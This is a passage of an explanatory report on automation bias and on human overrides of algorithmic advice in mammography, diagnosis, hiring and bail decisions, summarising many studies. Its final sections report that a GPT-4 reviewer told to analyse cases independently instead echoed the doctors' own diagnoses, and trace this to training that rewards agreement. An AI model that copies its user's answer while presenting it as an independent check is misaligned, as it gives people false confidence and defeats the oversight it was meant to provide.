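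Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) then reanalysed the original trial in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* to see whether its average concealed opposite effects. They scored each cancer's difficulty as the share of readers who missed it without the marks, and each reader's discriminating ability as the share of cancers recalled minus the share of healthy women recalled. With the marks, the 44 less discriminating readers became 1.6 percentage points more likely to recall the 45 easier cancers, while the six most discriminating readers became 14.5 points less likely to recall the 15 hardest.

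The gain is about 32 extra detections in 1,980 readings, and the loss is about 13 missed detections in only 90. An average over all 50 readers and 60 cancers combines the two. The pattern also makes sense because the software had failed to mark most of the difficult cancers. A missing mark could lead a reader to dismiss a cancer they would have found alone, but it made no difference to a weaker reader who would have missed that cancer anyway.

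The analysis was exploratory, and Povyakalo and colleagues set the cutoffs between easy and hard cancers, and between better and worse readers, after looking at the data. They also identified the best readers by their unaided results, and people selected for high scores tend to score lower the next time, with or without software. Povyakalo and colleagues think this explains little of the loss because discriminating ability was not significantly related to sensitivity, but that finding rests on only six readers. If the effect is real, it occurred even though readers in the trial were instructed to examine the films in the normal way before looking at the marks.

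### Wrong suggestions and missing prompts

R2 ImageChecker only marked suspicious areas on a mammogram. Later systems also suggest a conclusion, which a radiologist can adopt. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a rating that the radiologists believed an AI system had produced. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the remaining 40 were wrong.

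| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The right-hand column is the catch rate. Subtracting the middle column from 100% gives the false-correction rate, which is about 20% for the inexperienced group and 18% for the very experienced group. At these rates, if 30% of suggestions are wrong, as in the test set, the inexperienced radiologists get 38% of their ratings wrong and the very experienced get 29% wrong. Copying every suggestion would get 30% wrong, which is better than the inexperienced group's result and barely worse than the very experienced group's.

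The radiologists received a suggestion with every reading, so the experiment cannot show how they would have rated the 12 mammograms unaided. Correct suggestions may have improved their ratings, in which case the gap overstates the harm done by wrong ones.

In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the UK screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial AI system. On the 14 cancers that the AI failed to flag, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Using the system therefore roughly doubled the share of these cancers that the readers also missed, from 29% to 61%.

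False prompts did not increase false alarms. On 14 healthy cases that the AI had wrongly flagged, specificity rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one of these cases, in which the software placed three prompts with suspicion scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers raised a false alarm without AI, but only two did with it, perhaps because they took the low scores as reassurance. In this small study, missing prompts were the dangerous error for experienced screeners. Experience also protected against false alarms in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, where inexperienced radiologists were more likely than the other two groups to follow suggestions that overstated the suspicion.

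The eye-tracking data only modestly support the idea that readers stopped looking. On the cancers that the AI missed, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with AI and 0.47 without, a drop of about 6%, which seems too small to explain the loss of nearly half their detections. Some readers probably looked at the tumour and, if unsure, dismissed it because there was no prompt. AuntMinnie reports that prompts did not save time overall, with median reading time rising from 25 seconds for cases without prompts to 34 seconds for cases with four or more.

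In another eye-tracking study, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, 12 radiologists read mammograms with and without an approved AI system. According to the radiology society RSNA (2025), the AI improved detection and helped the radiologists devote more attention to suspicious areas. The two studies' results are compatible because the software influences where readers look. This helps when it marks a tumour, but makes the tumour harder to find when it marks the wrong place or nothing at all.

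Experience gave much stronger protection in a simulation reported in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026). Twenty radiology residents read 15 invented cases, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk that was either sensible or wrong by 33 to 80 percentage points. Wrong estimates cut early-stage residents' share of correct management decisions from 77.3% to 45.3% overall, and from 92% to 48% for cancers. Advanced residents' share hardly changed, at 90.7% with sensible estimates and 89.3% with wrong ones.

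The residents read written reports rather than images, though, so a trained resident could see that a 10% risk did not fit the description of a malignant mass. A radiologist who has to decide whether a faint shadow is there at all has less evidence to check the AI's advice against. This difference may be why the advanced residents resisted the wrong estimates almost completely, while the most experienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study still went wrong more than half the time.

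### Trained doctors and a language model

Teaching people that AI makes mistakes is an obvious remedy. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half received the recommendations unaltered, and the other half received versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of each group consulted the model.

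Three physicians scored the doctors' answers, including the reasoning and proposed next steps, without knowing which group each doctor was in. Doctors averaged 84.9% in the group given unaltered advice and 73.3% in the group given some flawed advice, a difference of 14.0 points after statistical adjustment. Their top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points. These averages probably understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because the advice contained no error in half of the second group's cases. If the second group did as well as the first on those cases, its average score on the flawed ones was about 28 points lower than the first group's.

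Sánchez points out that the trial cannot show whether the course helped, because all the doctors had taken it. Wrong advice might have affected untrained doctors more. The trial does show that 20 hours of training is not enough to make doctors immune to it.

Sánchez suggests that a language model's errors could be especially hard to catch because checking a diagnosis written in fluent prose takes nearly as much reasoning as making one, whereas a radiologist can check a box on an image by looking inside it. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. Part of the problem is also not specific to AI. In an experiment Sánchez describes, the same wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether it was attributed to an AI or to a human expert.

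### Biased recommendations in hiring

Hiring has no test like a biopsy to confirm the right choice, but an experimenter can match candidates so closely that any systematic preference between groups must be a mistake. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) showed 528 people in the United States sets of five résumés for one of 16 jobs. Four had work histories matched for quality, two from White men and two from men of one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic). The fifth was from an unqualified man, included to catch inattentive participants. Participants had four minutes to choose three candidates, so anyone who avoided the unqualified man had to pick two from one racial group and one from the other.

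Each participant first chose without AI, then did three more sets with simulated AI recommendations. In one set the AI recommended both groups equally, in another it had a moderate racial bias, and in another a severe one. The moderate bias matched the rate at which three real language models preferred White candidates in a similar task, or reversed that preference. The severe bias recommended both candidates from one group and none from the other. The table shows how often the AI's recommendations and people's choices favoured White candidates over the 1,526 sets analysed.

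| AI's recommendations | High-status jobs: AI | High-status jobs: people | Low-status jobs: AI | Low-status jobs: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% | – | 41.4% |
| Neutral | 50.0% | 48.8% | 50.0% | 53.7% |
| Moderate bias for White candidates | 73.7% | 75.0% | 76.5% | 70.4% |
| Moderate bias against White candidates | 26.3% | 25.0% | 23.5% | 22.7% |
| Severe bias for White candidates | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% |
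| Severe bias against White candidates | 0% | 9.3% | 0% | 13.8% |

When the AI was moderately biased, people's choices were within about six points of the AI's. When it was severely biased, they chose the group it favoured 85% to 91% of the time. The gap between their choices and the AI's was statistically significant only under severe bias, so some people did resist it. But without AI, the same people had shown no clear racial preference, so the AI introduced a bias that the human check was supposed to remove.

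Doubting the AI did not reliably protect people either. Among those who rated its recommendations as poor, the chance of favouring White candidates for high-status jobs still fell by 44.6% when the AI recommended only non-White candidates. People who called the recommendations unimportant changed their choices by 4% on average when a severe bias followed common stereotypes, but by 49.3% when it went against them. These comparisons were exploratory, but they suggest that a firm can't find out how much its recruiters rely on an AI by asking them.

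Wilson and colleagues also tried a mild intervention, an implicit association test. It measures how quickly people sort words and pictures into paired categories, here race and social status, to reveal associations they may not be aware of. Some employers use such tests in bias training. Participants who took the test before screening résumés selected candidates who went against the job's stereotype about 13% more often than those who took it afterwards. The evidence is weak, because the overall interaction between job status and test timing was significant but none of the individual comparisons was. The test also shifted which candidates people preferred, which doesn't mean it made them better at noticing a biased recommendation.

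### When better AI means less checking

If people defer to AI because it is usually right, a more accurate AI should make them defer more. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models this with a recruiter who must accept or reject a candidate. The AI gives a signal of the candidate's quality, and the recruiter can either follow it or spend effort $C$ to find out the truth, measured on a scale where a correct decision is worth 1. If $P$ is the probability that the candidate is good given the signal, checking is worthwhile only when $P$ lies between $C$ and $1-C$. A more accurate AI produces more probabilities close to 0 or 1, so the recruiter checks fewer candidates.

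The table uses Dell'Acqua's formulas to show the consequences when half the candidates are good and checking costs 0.2.

| AI alone is wrong | Candidates left unchecked | Final decisions wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 10% | 1.4% |
| 25% | 40% | 4.0% |
| 12.5% | 74% | 3.7% |
| 3% | 94% | 1.2% |

In the model, reducing the AI's error rate from 35% to 25% nearly triples the final errors, because the recruiter's checking declines faster than the AI improves. The joint error rate falls again only when the AI is very accurate. The recruiter is acting rationally, because for them the effort saved outweighs the harm from the extra errors. An employer who bears that harm but doesn't do the checking may judge this tradeoff differently. The model assumes that effort always reveals the truth, which overstates how well people check.

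Dell’Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, who each reviewed 44 résumés for a software engineering job. The recruiters had to pick people with strong mathematical ability. The applications came from an OECD skills survey that included mathematics scores, so Dell’Acqua could check the recruiters' choices against them. He randomly assigned each recruiter a perfect AI, a good one, a weaker one or none, and told them which they had. Recruiters with higher-quality AI judged less accurately than those with lower-quality AI. Those with the weaker AI spent longer on each résumé, put in more effort and were less likely to select the recommended candidate automatically. They also improved as they went along.

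Experienced recruiters drove these results. Their willingness to think independently helped when the AI was weak but hurt when it was perfect. Some of the harm with the best AI therefore came from recruiters overriding correct advice, not from inattention.

Later studies support parts of this account. Wilson and colleagues found that people who thought highly of the AI's recommendations tended to make more biased choices, which fits the idea that trust replaces checking. Taib and colleagues found slightly less visual search where the AI had missed a cancer. But both teams, like Dratsch's and Qazi's, compared wrong advice with right advice or no advice, and did not vary how good the AI was overall. The stronger claim, that a better AI can produce worse joint decisions, still rests mainly on Dell'Acqua's experiment.

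Reduced effort may also weaken the skill needed for checking. Sánchez reports a study of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres, which compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI detection. The share in which the doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was not randomised, so a change in the patients or the season could explain the drop. If the AI did cause it, the doctors' catch rate would fall even when they were trying hard.

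### From the laboratory to practice

Nearly all of this evidence comes from artificial situations. Dratsch and colleagues used a fictitious AI, Wilson and colleagues simulated one, and Qazi and colleagues inserted errors into a real model's output. Planted errors may be more or less obvious than the ones a working system makes. Wilson and colleagues also recruited their participants online from the general public, and most had little or no experience of hiring.

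The error rates were high as well. The suggestions were wrong in 30% of Dratsch and colleagues' test cases and in half of the altered set in Qazi and colleagues' trial. The software had missed 35% of the cancers in Taib and colleagues' set and 67% in Alberdi and colleagues'. These studies need many such cases because they measure what happens when the AI is wrong, but this makes their overall results a poor guide to the net effect in a clinic. Suppose a system misses 10% of cancers and readers lose 32 points of sensitivity on those cancers, the loss found in Taib and colleagues' study. Overall sensitivity falls by 3.2 points, so the system still helps on balance if correct prompts raise sensitivity on the other 90% by more than about 3.6 points.

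The loss on each AI error would not necessarily be smaller in practice. People who see an error every few cases may become suspicious, which is why Alberdi and colleagues disguised the failures in their set. Someone who sees one error a month has little reason to stay alert. Recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study checked more when they had the weaker AI, so experiments with many planted errors could underestimate how readily people accept rare errors.

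Participants also faced no real consequences for their mistakes, such as a harmed patient, a lawsuit or a bad hire. In RSNA's announcement of the mammography experiment, Dratsch suggested that making users feel accountable for their decisions can reduce automation bias. If so, laboratory studies might exaggerate the bias. But Dell'Acqua rewarded recruiters for accuracy, and those with better AI still put in less effort.

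Data from real practice are sparse and mixed. *Improved Cancer Detection Using Artificial Intelligence* cites a 2015 study of more than 300,000 patients and 271 radiologists at 66 US facilities, which found that older marking software brought no benefit and significantly lowered sensitivity. That fits the City University findings, although the study was retrospective and the software is long out of date. More recently, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* looked for signs that doctors in a real-world trial were adopting a chatbot's assessments. A classifier could hardly distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not, and diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. This is encouraging, but the comparison pooled all consultations. If the chatbot was seldom wrong, doctors could have accepted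 most of its errors without changing the overall pattern of their notes.

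## When judges and hiring managers overrule the algorithm

People who receive AI advice can also make the opposite mistake and reject advice that was right. An override is in effect a bet that the AI is wrong in this particular case. Suppose the AI's yes-or-no recommendations are wrong in a share $b$ of cases, a person overrides a share $o$ of all recommendations, and a share $h$ of those overrides correct a real error. Each override either removes an error or creates one, so the final error rate is

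$$b + o(1-2h).$$

Overriding lowers the error rate only if more than half of the overrides are right. If the AI is wrong in 20% of cases and a person overrides 10% of its recommendations at random, only a fifth of the overrides are right, and the error rate rises to 26%. To keep the error rate at 20%, the person has to find cases in which the AI errs two and a half times as often as usual.

Selective override, which means overriding some recommendations and not others, improves decisions only if the person knows something relevant that the AI doesn't, or weighs the same facts better. An override is worthwhile when it is more likely to be right than wrong, assuming both kinds of error are equally bad. But if a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, raising an alarm against the AI's advice is worthwhile whenever the chance of being right exceeds 20%. Two people with the same information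 can therefore have good reasons to override in different cases if they disagree about how bad each error is, so anyone measuring the quality of overrides has to separate skill from preference.

### Sixty-two bail judges

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020 in a large mid-Atlantic city. A points-based tool scored each defendant and recommended detaining the 16% with the highest risk of a new arrest and releasing the rest, with or without regular check-ins. The judges overrode 12% of the release recommendations and 54% of the detention recommendations, or 18% overall.

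Some overrides may reflect only a preference for jailing more or fewer people than the tool's designers intended. To set these aside, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the tool at the judge's own release rate. For example, they compared a judge who released 80% of defendants with a rule that releases the 80% with the lowest risk scores. They measured the misconduct rate, which is the share of released defendants who miss court or get arrested again before their case ends. Whatever release rate a judge prefers, one who ranks defendants exactly as the tool does will have the same misconduct rate as the tool, and one who predicts misconduct better will have a lower rate.

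Because of the selective labels problem, the researchers couldn't observe the outcomes of people whom the tool would have released but the judge jailed. They used the court's rota to estimate them. About 60 judges took turns in a court that sat day and night, so the judge a defendant faced depended only on the time of the arrest and luck. Each judge therefore saw a similar mix of defendants, and the researchers could use the outcomes of people whom lenient judges released in place of the missing outcomes of similar people whom strict judges jailed.

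Some judges released nearly all the defendants whom the tool recommended for release, and others released noticeably fewer. Angelova and colleagues plotted each judge's release rate for this group against the misconduct rate among those released, drew the best-fitting line through the 62 points, and extended it to a release rate of 100%. This gave an estimated misconduct rate of 13.8% if the court had released the whole group. The same method gives 14.7% for all defendants, including those whom the tool recommended for jail. Repeating it at other cut-offs gives the tool's misconduct rate for every release rate from about 70% to 100%.

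This argument depends mostly on the rota. Without it, the data would be consistent with anywhere from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the tool, depending on what one assumed about the people in jail.

In a study by Angelova and colleagues, published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025, judges' overrides of the algorithm raised the misconduct rate by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and 10% did better. Nearly 70% did worse than if they had chosen at random whom to release, although this estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 14 points. The 90% and 10% figures appear in the published abstract, and the others come from the 2023 working paper.

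These judges appear to have done worse than chance. The defendants they released had a misconduct rate of 15.9%, while a court that released people at random would see a rate of 14.7%, whatever share it released. The margin of error is wide enough to include no difference. Since the judges released 83% of all defendants, the two rates imply that the people they jailed would have had a rate of only about 9%. Angelova and colleagues point out that releasing everybody would therefore have lowered the misconduct rate among those released. But it would have raised the number of incidents from about 132 to 147 per 1,000 defendants, because more people would have been free to cause them.

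The judges' goals don't seem to explain these results. The law in this city lets them consider only the risk of misconduct, and although they might care more about violence than about missed court dates, the results are similar when the researchers count only new arrests for violence. When the researchers weight each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges do worse than the tool. Judges who did badly in the first half of their cases also tended to do badly in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for noise, so bad luck doesn't explain the pattern.

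The study has two limits that matter for other courts. It compares judges who have the tool with the tool alone, so it doesn't show whether judges decide better with the tool than without it. A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, was designed to test that. The judges also had little information, since they generally decided from a written report, before a video hearing that lasted less than five minutes and that prosecutors almost never attended. Judges who hear more about each defendant have more information that the tool lacks, which could make their overrides better or just less consistent.

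### What the better judges did differently

Angelova and colleagues found that the better judges overrode the tool about as often as the worse judges, at similar risk scores, and for defendants who looked similar on the facts that the tool used. To find out why the better judges did better, the researchers trained a model to predict each group's release decisions from those facts alone. The two groups' predicted decisions performed almost identically, and slightly worse than the tool. But the better judges' real decisions beat their predicted ones, while the worse judges' real decisions fell short of theirs. The groups therefore probably differed in how they used information outside the tool, such as the details of the charge or a note about mental illness.

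The worse judges gave too much weight to details that predict little. They were much less likely than the better judges to release someone with no telephone number or an out-of-state address. They were more likely to release people with real warning signs, such as a charge of violence against an adult or a pretrial officer's note that the defendant posed a threat.

Other defendants' cases also swayed the judges. After a judge heard a case in which a defendant on pretrial release faced a new charge of homicide or another serious violent crime, the judge's release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.4 points over the next four shifts. Only the worse judges' release rates fell measurably. The drop was 10 points for non-white defendants and less than 1 point for white defendants. If the judges had been picking out the riskier people to detain, the misconduct rate among those released should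 have fallen, but it did not fall measurably.

The better judges set money bail about 10 percentage points less often. They more often ordered supervision (by 13 points) or conditions concerning drugs and alcohol (by 9). In a survey answered by 28 of the judges, the better ones reported giving less weight to race and more to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources. Treatment and supervision may themselves prevent misconduct, so part of the better judges' advantage could come from what they arranged for the people they released, rather than from better predictions about whom to release.

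### Managers who hire against the test

A similar pattern appears in hiring. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that began testing applicants for low-skilled service jobs. Managers saw the test's recommendations but could hire whomever they liked. According to an earlier version of the paper, the test reached 131 locations at different times, so the researchers could compare hiring with and without it. ERE's *Tests Are Better at Hiring Than You*, a trade-press account of the research, reports that testing lengthened the time people stayed in the job by 15%.

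Hoffman and colleagues found that when managers faced similar pools of applicants, those who appeared to hire against a hiring test's recommendations more often ended up with worse hires on average. According to ERE, people hired for reasons other than their test results were more likely to quit or lose the job. A manager can have a good reason to overrule the test, such as something that came out in an interview. But if managers mostly had good reasons, those who overruled the test more often should have made better hires, or at least no worse ones. The researchers conclude that managers often overrule the test because of bias or error, and not only because they have information the test doesn't capture.

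Because of selective labels, nobody can score these overrides case by case, so comparing managers' average results makes sense. Unlike the bail judges' cases, though, applicants were not assigned by rota, so some difference between workplaces could still explain part of the gap. Length of stay is also only one measure of a good hire.

In the hiring study, more overriding was associated with worse results, but in the bail study, how often a judge overrode the tool had no measurable relation to how well the judge did. An employer or court that treats a high override count as a warning sign may therefore be right in one setting and wrong in another.

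### Following advice to avoid blame

A decision-maker who overrides an algorithm risks their reputation as well as being wrong about the case. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) used a change in Kentucky law to study the reputational risk separately. Kentucky's judges could already find out whether a points-based tool rated a defendant as low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011, a new law recommended that they set no money bail for anyone at low or moderate risk. Albright reasons that if a recommendation matters only for the information it carries, judges' decisions should not have changed, because they already had access to the same risk levels.

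After the law, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants who received no money bail rose by 15 percentage points from 31%, with no similar rise among high-risk defendants. Albright then compared defendants on either side of the cutoff between moderate risk (a score of 13) and high risk (a score of 14), who were almost equally risky. Being just below the cutoff raised the chance of avoiding money bail by 6.5 percentage points before the law and by 12.7 after it. The difference of 6.2 percentage points is the effect of the recommendation, an increase of about 40% relative to the 16% of defendants just above the cutoff who avoided money bail. Some judges had probably ignored the risk levels until the law made them mandatory, and allowing for this gives a range of 30% to 40%.

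Albright's explanation is that a lenient recommendation shifted blame away from judges, who can be blamed for a mistaken release but hardly ever for a mistaken detention. As Albright told McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature". The results fit this explanation but don't prove it. Judges also had to give a reason for going against the recommendation, although a couple of words were enough, and some may have wanted to respect the legislature's wishes. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* offers a more general theory, in which people treat a recommendation as a default and see a downside to deviating from it even if their beliefs about the case haven't changed.

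Elections provide further evidence that judges respond to scrutiny. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that bail judges facing re-election in competitive partisan races became much more likely just before the vote to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates changed little throughout. Dratsch's suggestion that accountability can protect radiologists from automation bias doesn't easily apply to these judges, because public scrutiny made them follow the advice more often without making them better at telling when it was right.

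Even in Kentucky, judges continued to override many of the recommendations. The American Constitution Society (2018) reports that full compliance would have raised the release rate among low- and moderate-risk defendants by 37 percentage points. The rate rose by 4 points, from 63% to 67%. The use of money bail changed far more, presumably because many of the defendants now released without paying would previously have paid bail and been released anyway.

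The Intercept (2020) describes a 2019 study which found that Kentucky judges were more likely to override a moderate score and set cash bail if the defendant was Black. Megan Stevenson, who studied the effects of the 2011 law, told the outlet that judges took "moderate" to mean low risk for white defendants but saw it as a sign of higher risk for Black defendants. A recommendation based only on the score can therefore widen the racial gap in bail, because judges still decide which defendants get the recommended leniency.

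### Giving AI too little weight

A person might override good advice because they underrate the AI or because they overrate themselves. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) tested how 227 professional radiologists combine AI predictions with their own judgment. The radiologists diagnosed past patient cases, sometimes with an AI's predictions and sometimes with contextual information the AI lacked. On average, the contextual information improved their performance, but the AI's predictions did not. They gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own readings, which is the correlation neglect described earlier.

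Underweighting the AI's score can produce a bad override. Suppose a radiologist's own reading puts the odds of pneumonia at 2 to 1 in favour, a 67% chance. The AI then gives a low score that is four times as common in healthy patients as in sick ones. If the two readings are independent, the odds should fall to 1 to 2, a 33% chance, and the radiologist should drop the diagnosis. A radiologist who treats the score as only one and a half times as common in healthy patients ends up at 57% and keeps the diagnosis.

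This also helps reconcile underweighting with automation bias. The radiologist in the example gave the score much less weight than it deserved but still moved 10 points towards it. If the score had been misleading, that shift would have made the radiologist's estimate somewhat less accurate. People can therefore underuse AI advice on average and still do worse when it is wrong.

In a newer experiment, reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), participants checked facts online with AI help. They responded too little to the AI's predictions and put in less effort when the AI was confident. In an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, the researchers distinguished "AI neglect", in which people treat the AI as less accurate than it is, from overconfidence, in which they treat their own information as more accurate than it is. Overconfidence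 explained most of the under-use. If that holds elsewhere, publishing an AI's accuracy will improve overrides less than showing people how often they are wrong themselves.

### The same wrong mark under two labels

In all these settings, the person overriding had to guess whether the AI was wrong. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested an error that people could check for themselves. The researchers showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with five answers, each already marked as correct or incorrect, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. The grade was plainly wrong, because the exercise had either four correct answers, which deserved an 8, or one, which deserved a 2. The researchers randomly told teachers that the grade came from a colleague or from an AI system, and asked them for their own grade. The table shows how far the teachers'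 grades were from the right one.

| Right grade | Average distance, "colleague" label | Average distance, "AI" label | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (proposed grade too harsh) | 1.38 | 1.58 | 0.30 |
| 2 (proposed grade too lenient) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11, not significant |

After adjustment for differences between teachers, the AI label left their grades 22% further from the right answer when the proposed grade was too harsh, but made no significant difference when the proposed grade was too lenient. The label's effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology, though the estimates for different groups overlap too much to be sure that the groups differ.

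It is less clear why harshness should matter. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the effect to teachers seeing the harsh AI as competent. This explanation is tentative, because the teachers rated the AI's competence only after grading, and in both conditions they rated human graders as more able than the AI.

The label contributed less to the error than the proposed grade itself. Teachers started from that grade and did not move far enough from it, whoever had supposedly given it. Leaving the 5 unchanged would have put them 3 points off. With the answers marked in front of them and a colleague's name on the grade, they were still 1.4 to 1.9 points off on average. The exercise was hypothetical, and teachers may take more care with a real student's grade, but real errors seldom come with a list of the correct answers.

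### How much discretion to leave

The case for restricting overrides is based on average results. Angelova and colleagues estimate that following the tool at the judges' existing release rates would prevent about 300 incidents of misconduct a year in their city. A more sophisticated machine-learning model would outperform 95% of the judges. The hiring study also supports restricting overrides. In radiology, Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless radiologists can learn to combine their own assessments with the AI's properly, it is usually best to give each case either to a person or to the AI, and rarely to a person with AI assistance. Under that arrangement, people and AI would not check each other's work in most cases.

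But a minority of judges override the tool well. Defendants released by the judges whom Angelova and colleagues classed as better had a misconduct rate 1.5 points below the tool's at the same release rate, and these judges also tended to produce smaller racial disparities. Banning overrides would lose the information behind those results. Angelova and colleagues also cite evidence on both sides from medicine. In one study, most departures from guidelines for treating atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, had no medical justification that the researchers could measure. In another, doctors and their close relatives followed guidelines on medication less often than other patients, perhaps because they knew better when the guidelines didn't fit.

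Letting only skilled people override the algorithm would be a compromise, but they are hard to identify. Years of experience, a law degree and a past as a prosecutor did not predict which judges were better. Only a career in law enforcement did, and former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. A judge's own record helps only slightly more. The average judge in the study released about 500 defendants, few enough that chance alone typically moves the misconduct rate by about 1.6 percentage points. That is two-thirds the size of the average harm from overriding, so a court that withdrew discretion from judges with poor records would often pick the wrong ones. Override counts don't solve the problem, because they don't show whether the overrides were right. The same is true in breast screening, where some second readers overturn AI more often than their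 colleagues do.

Another approach is to let judges keep their discretion but improve the information and training they rely on. Angelova and colleagues suggest adding to the tool the kinds of information the better judges used, and teaching the other judges to ignore a defendant's race and to consider ability to pay before setting money bail. If the better judges' advantage came from a few facts that can be recorded, a revised tool could capture much of it. It would still miss unusual facts that nobody thought to list, and overrides can help most when such facts matter.

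They also propose giving judges regular feedback on released defendants who went on to miss court or face a new arrest. This would help with only some of the errors, because slightly more than half of the overrides in their city jailed someone the tool would have released, and judges get no feedback when those decisions are wrong.

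## When AI checks human decisions

Some AI systems review decisions that people have already made, unlike bail tools and hiring tests, which advise before a person decides. If the software finds signs of a mistake, it alerts the person who made the decision or a separate reviewer, who may or may not act on it. People stay in charge, and the software can check every case, which few organisations have the staff to do by hand.

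### From error to correction

Three things have to happen before this kind of check corrects an error. The error must be visible in the record that the AI reads, the AI must flag it, and the person who receives the alert must change the decision to the right one. If $v$ is the share of errors that are visible, $d$ the share of visible errors that the AI flags, and $a$ the share of correct alerts on which people act properly, then the catch rate is $v \times d \times a$. There is also harm to subtract. If the AI raises a false alert on a share $q$ of right decisions, and people wrongly give in to a share $w$ of those alerts, the error rate falls by

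$$e\,vda - (1-e)\,qw,$$

where $e$ is the error rate before checking. Every alert also takes time to read, whether or not it is right.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 decisions are wrong and 70 of those errors are visible. If the AI flags 80% of the visible errors, it raises 56 correct alerts. If people act properly on half of those, they correct 28 errors. If the AI also raises 45 false alerts, and people change 5 correct decisions to wrong ones because of them, the net gain is 23 correct decisions. Flagging every visible error would raise the number of corrections to 35, but persuading people to act properly on 80% of the original 56 correct alerts would raise it to about 45.

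The shares also affect one another. A lower alert threshold increases $d$ but also produces more false alerts. People who see too many false alerts begin to ignore the true ones, which designers call alert fatigue.

### An AI reviewer that has seen the answer

The detection rate can also fall if the AI repeats the answer it is meant to check. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) came across this in *From Tool to Teammate*, which tested a version of GPT-4 instructed to work as a diagnostic colleague. They gave 70 US doctors an hour to diagnose up to six written cases. One group of 27 saw the model's analysis before answering. The other 43 answered first with the help of ordinary references, then pasted the case and their answers into the system. The model was supposed to analyse the case independently, compare its conclusions with the doctor's and criticise both. The doctors could then revise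 their answers.

Physicians scored each answer without knowing its source, using a 19-point scale that covered the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the next steps. Doctors averaged 85% when the AI went first, 82% when it went second and 75% without it. The 75% comes from the answers that the group using the AI second gave before consulting it, so part of that group's gain may reflect a second look at the case. The trial was designed to detect a 10-point difference, so it was too small to show which order is better. The model alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from the assisted doctors' scores.

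In the second group, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose after the AI's review in 52 cases and fell in 12, about 8% of the total.

The model was instructed to do its own analysis "BEFORE making any consideration of the physician's input information", but the researcher running the sessions noticed that its analyses looked a lot like the doctors' answers. To check, the team took 29 cases from each group, matched by patient, and compared the model's lists with the three diagnoses that doctors in the second group had first written down. All three appeared in the model's list in 48% of cases when it was given those diagnoses, and in 3% when it wasn't. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%. The team planned this comparison only after seeing the transcripts, and the sample is small, but a gap of 14 cases to 1 in the diagnoses is unlikely to be chance.

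It can be reasonable for a model to repeat a doctor's diagnoses, because the doctor's opinion is evidence that a human colleague would also consider. But the doctor may mistake the repetition for an independent opinion, which is another case of correlation neglect. In the second group, 97% of doctors agreed that seeing the model's recommendations had increased their confidence in their diagnoses, but the extra confidence had no basis where the model had copied those diagnoses.

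### Why training can reward agreement

One likely cause is reinforcement learning from human feedback, according to *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, 2026). In this stage of training, people compare a model's answers and say which they prefer. Developers then adjust the model to produce more answers of the kind people preferred.

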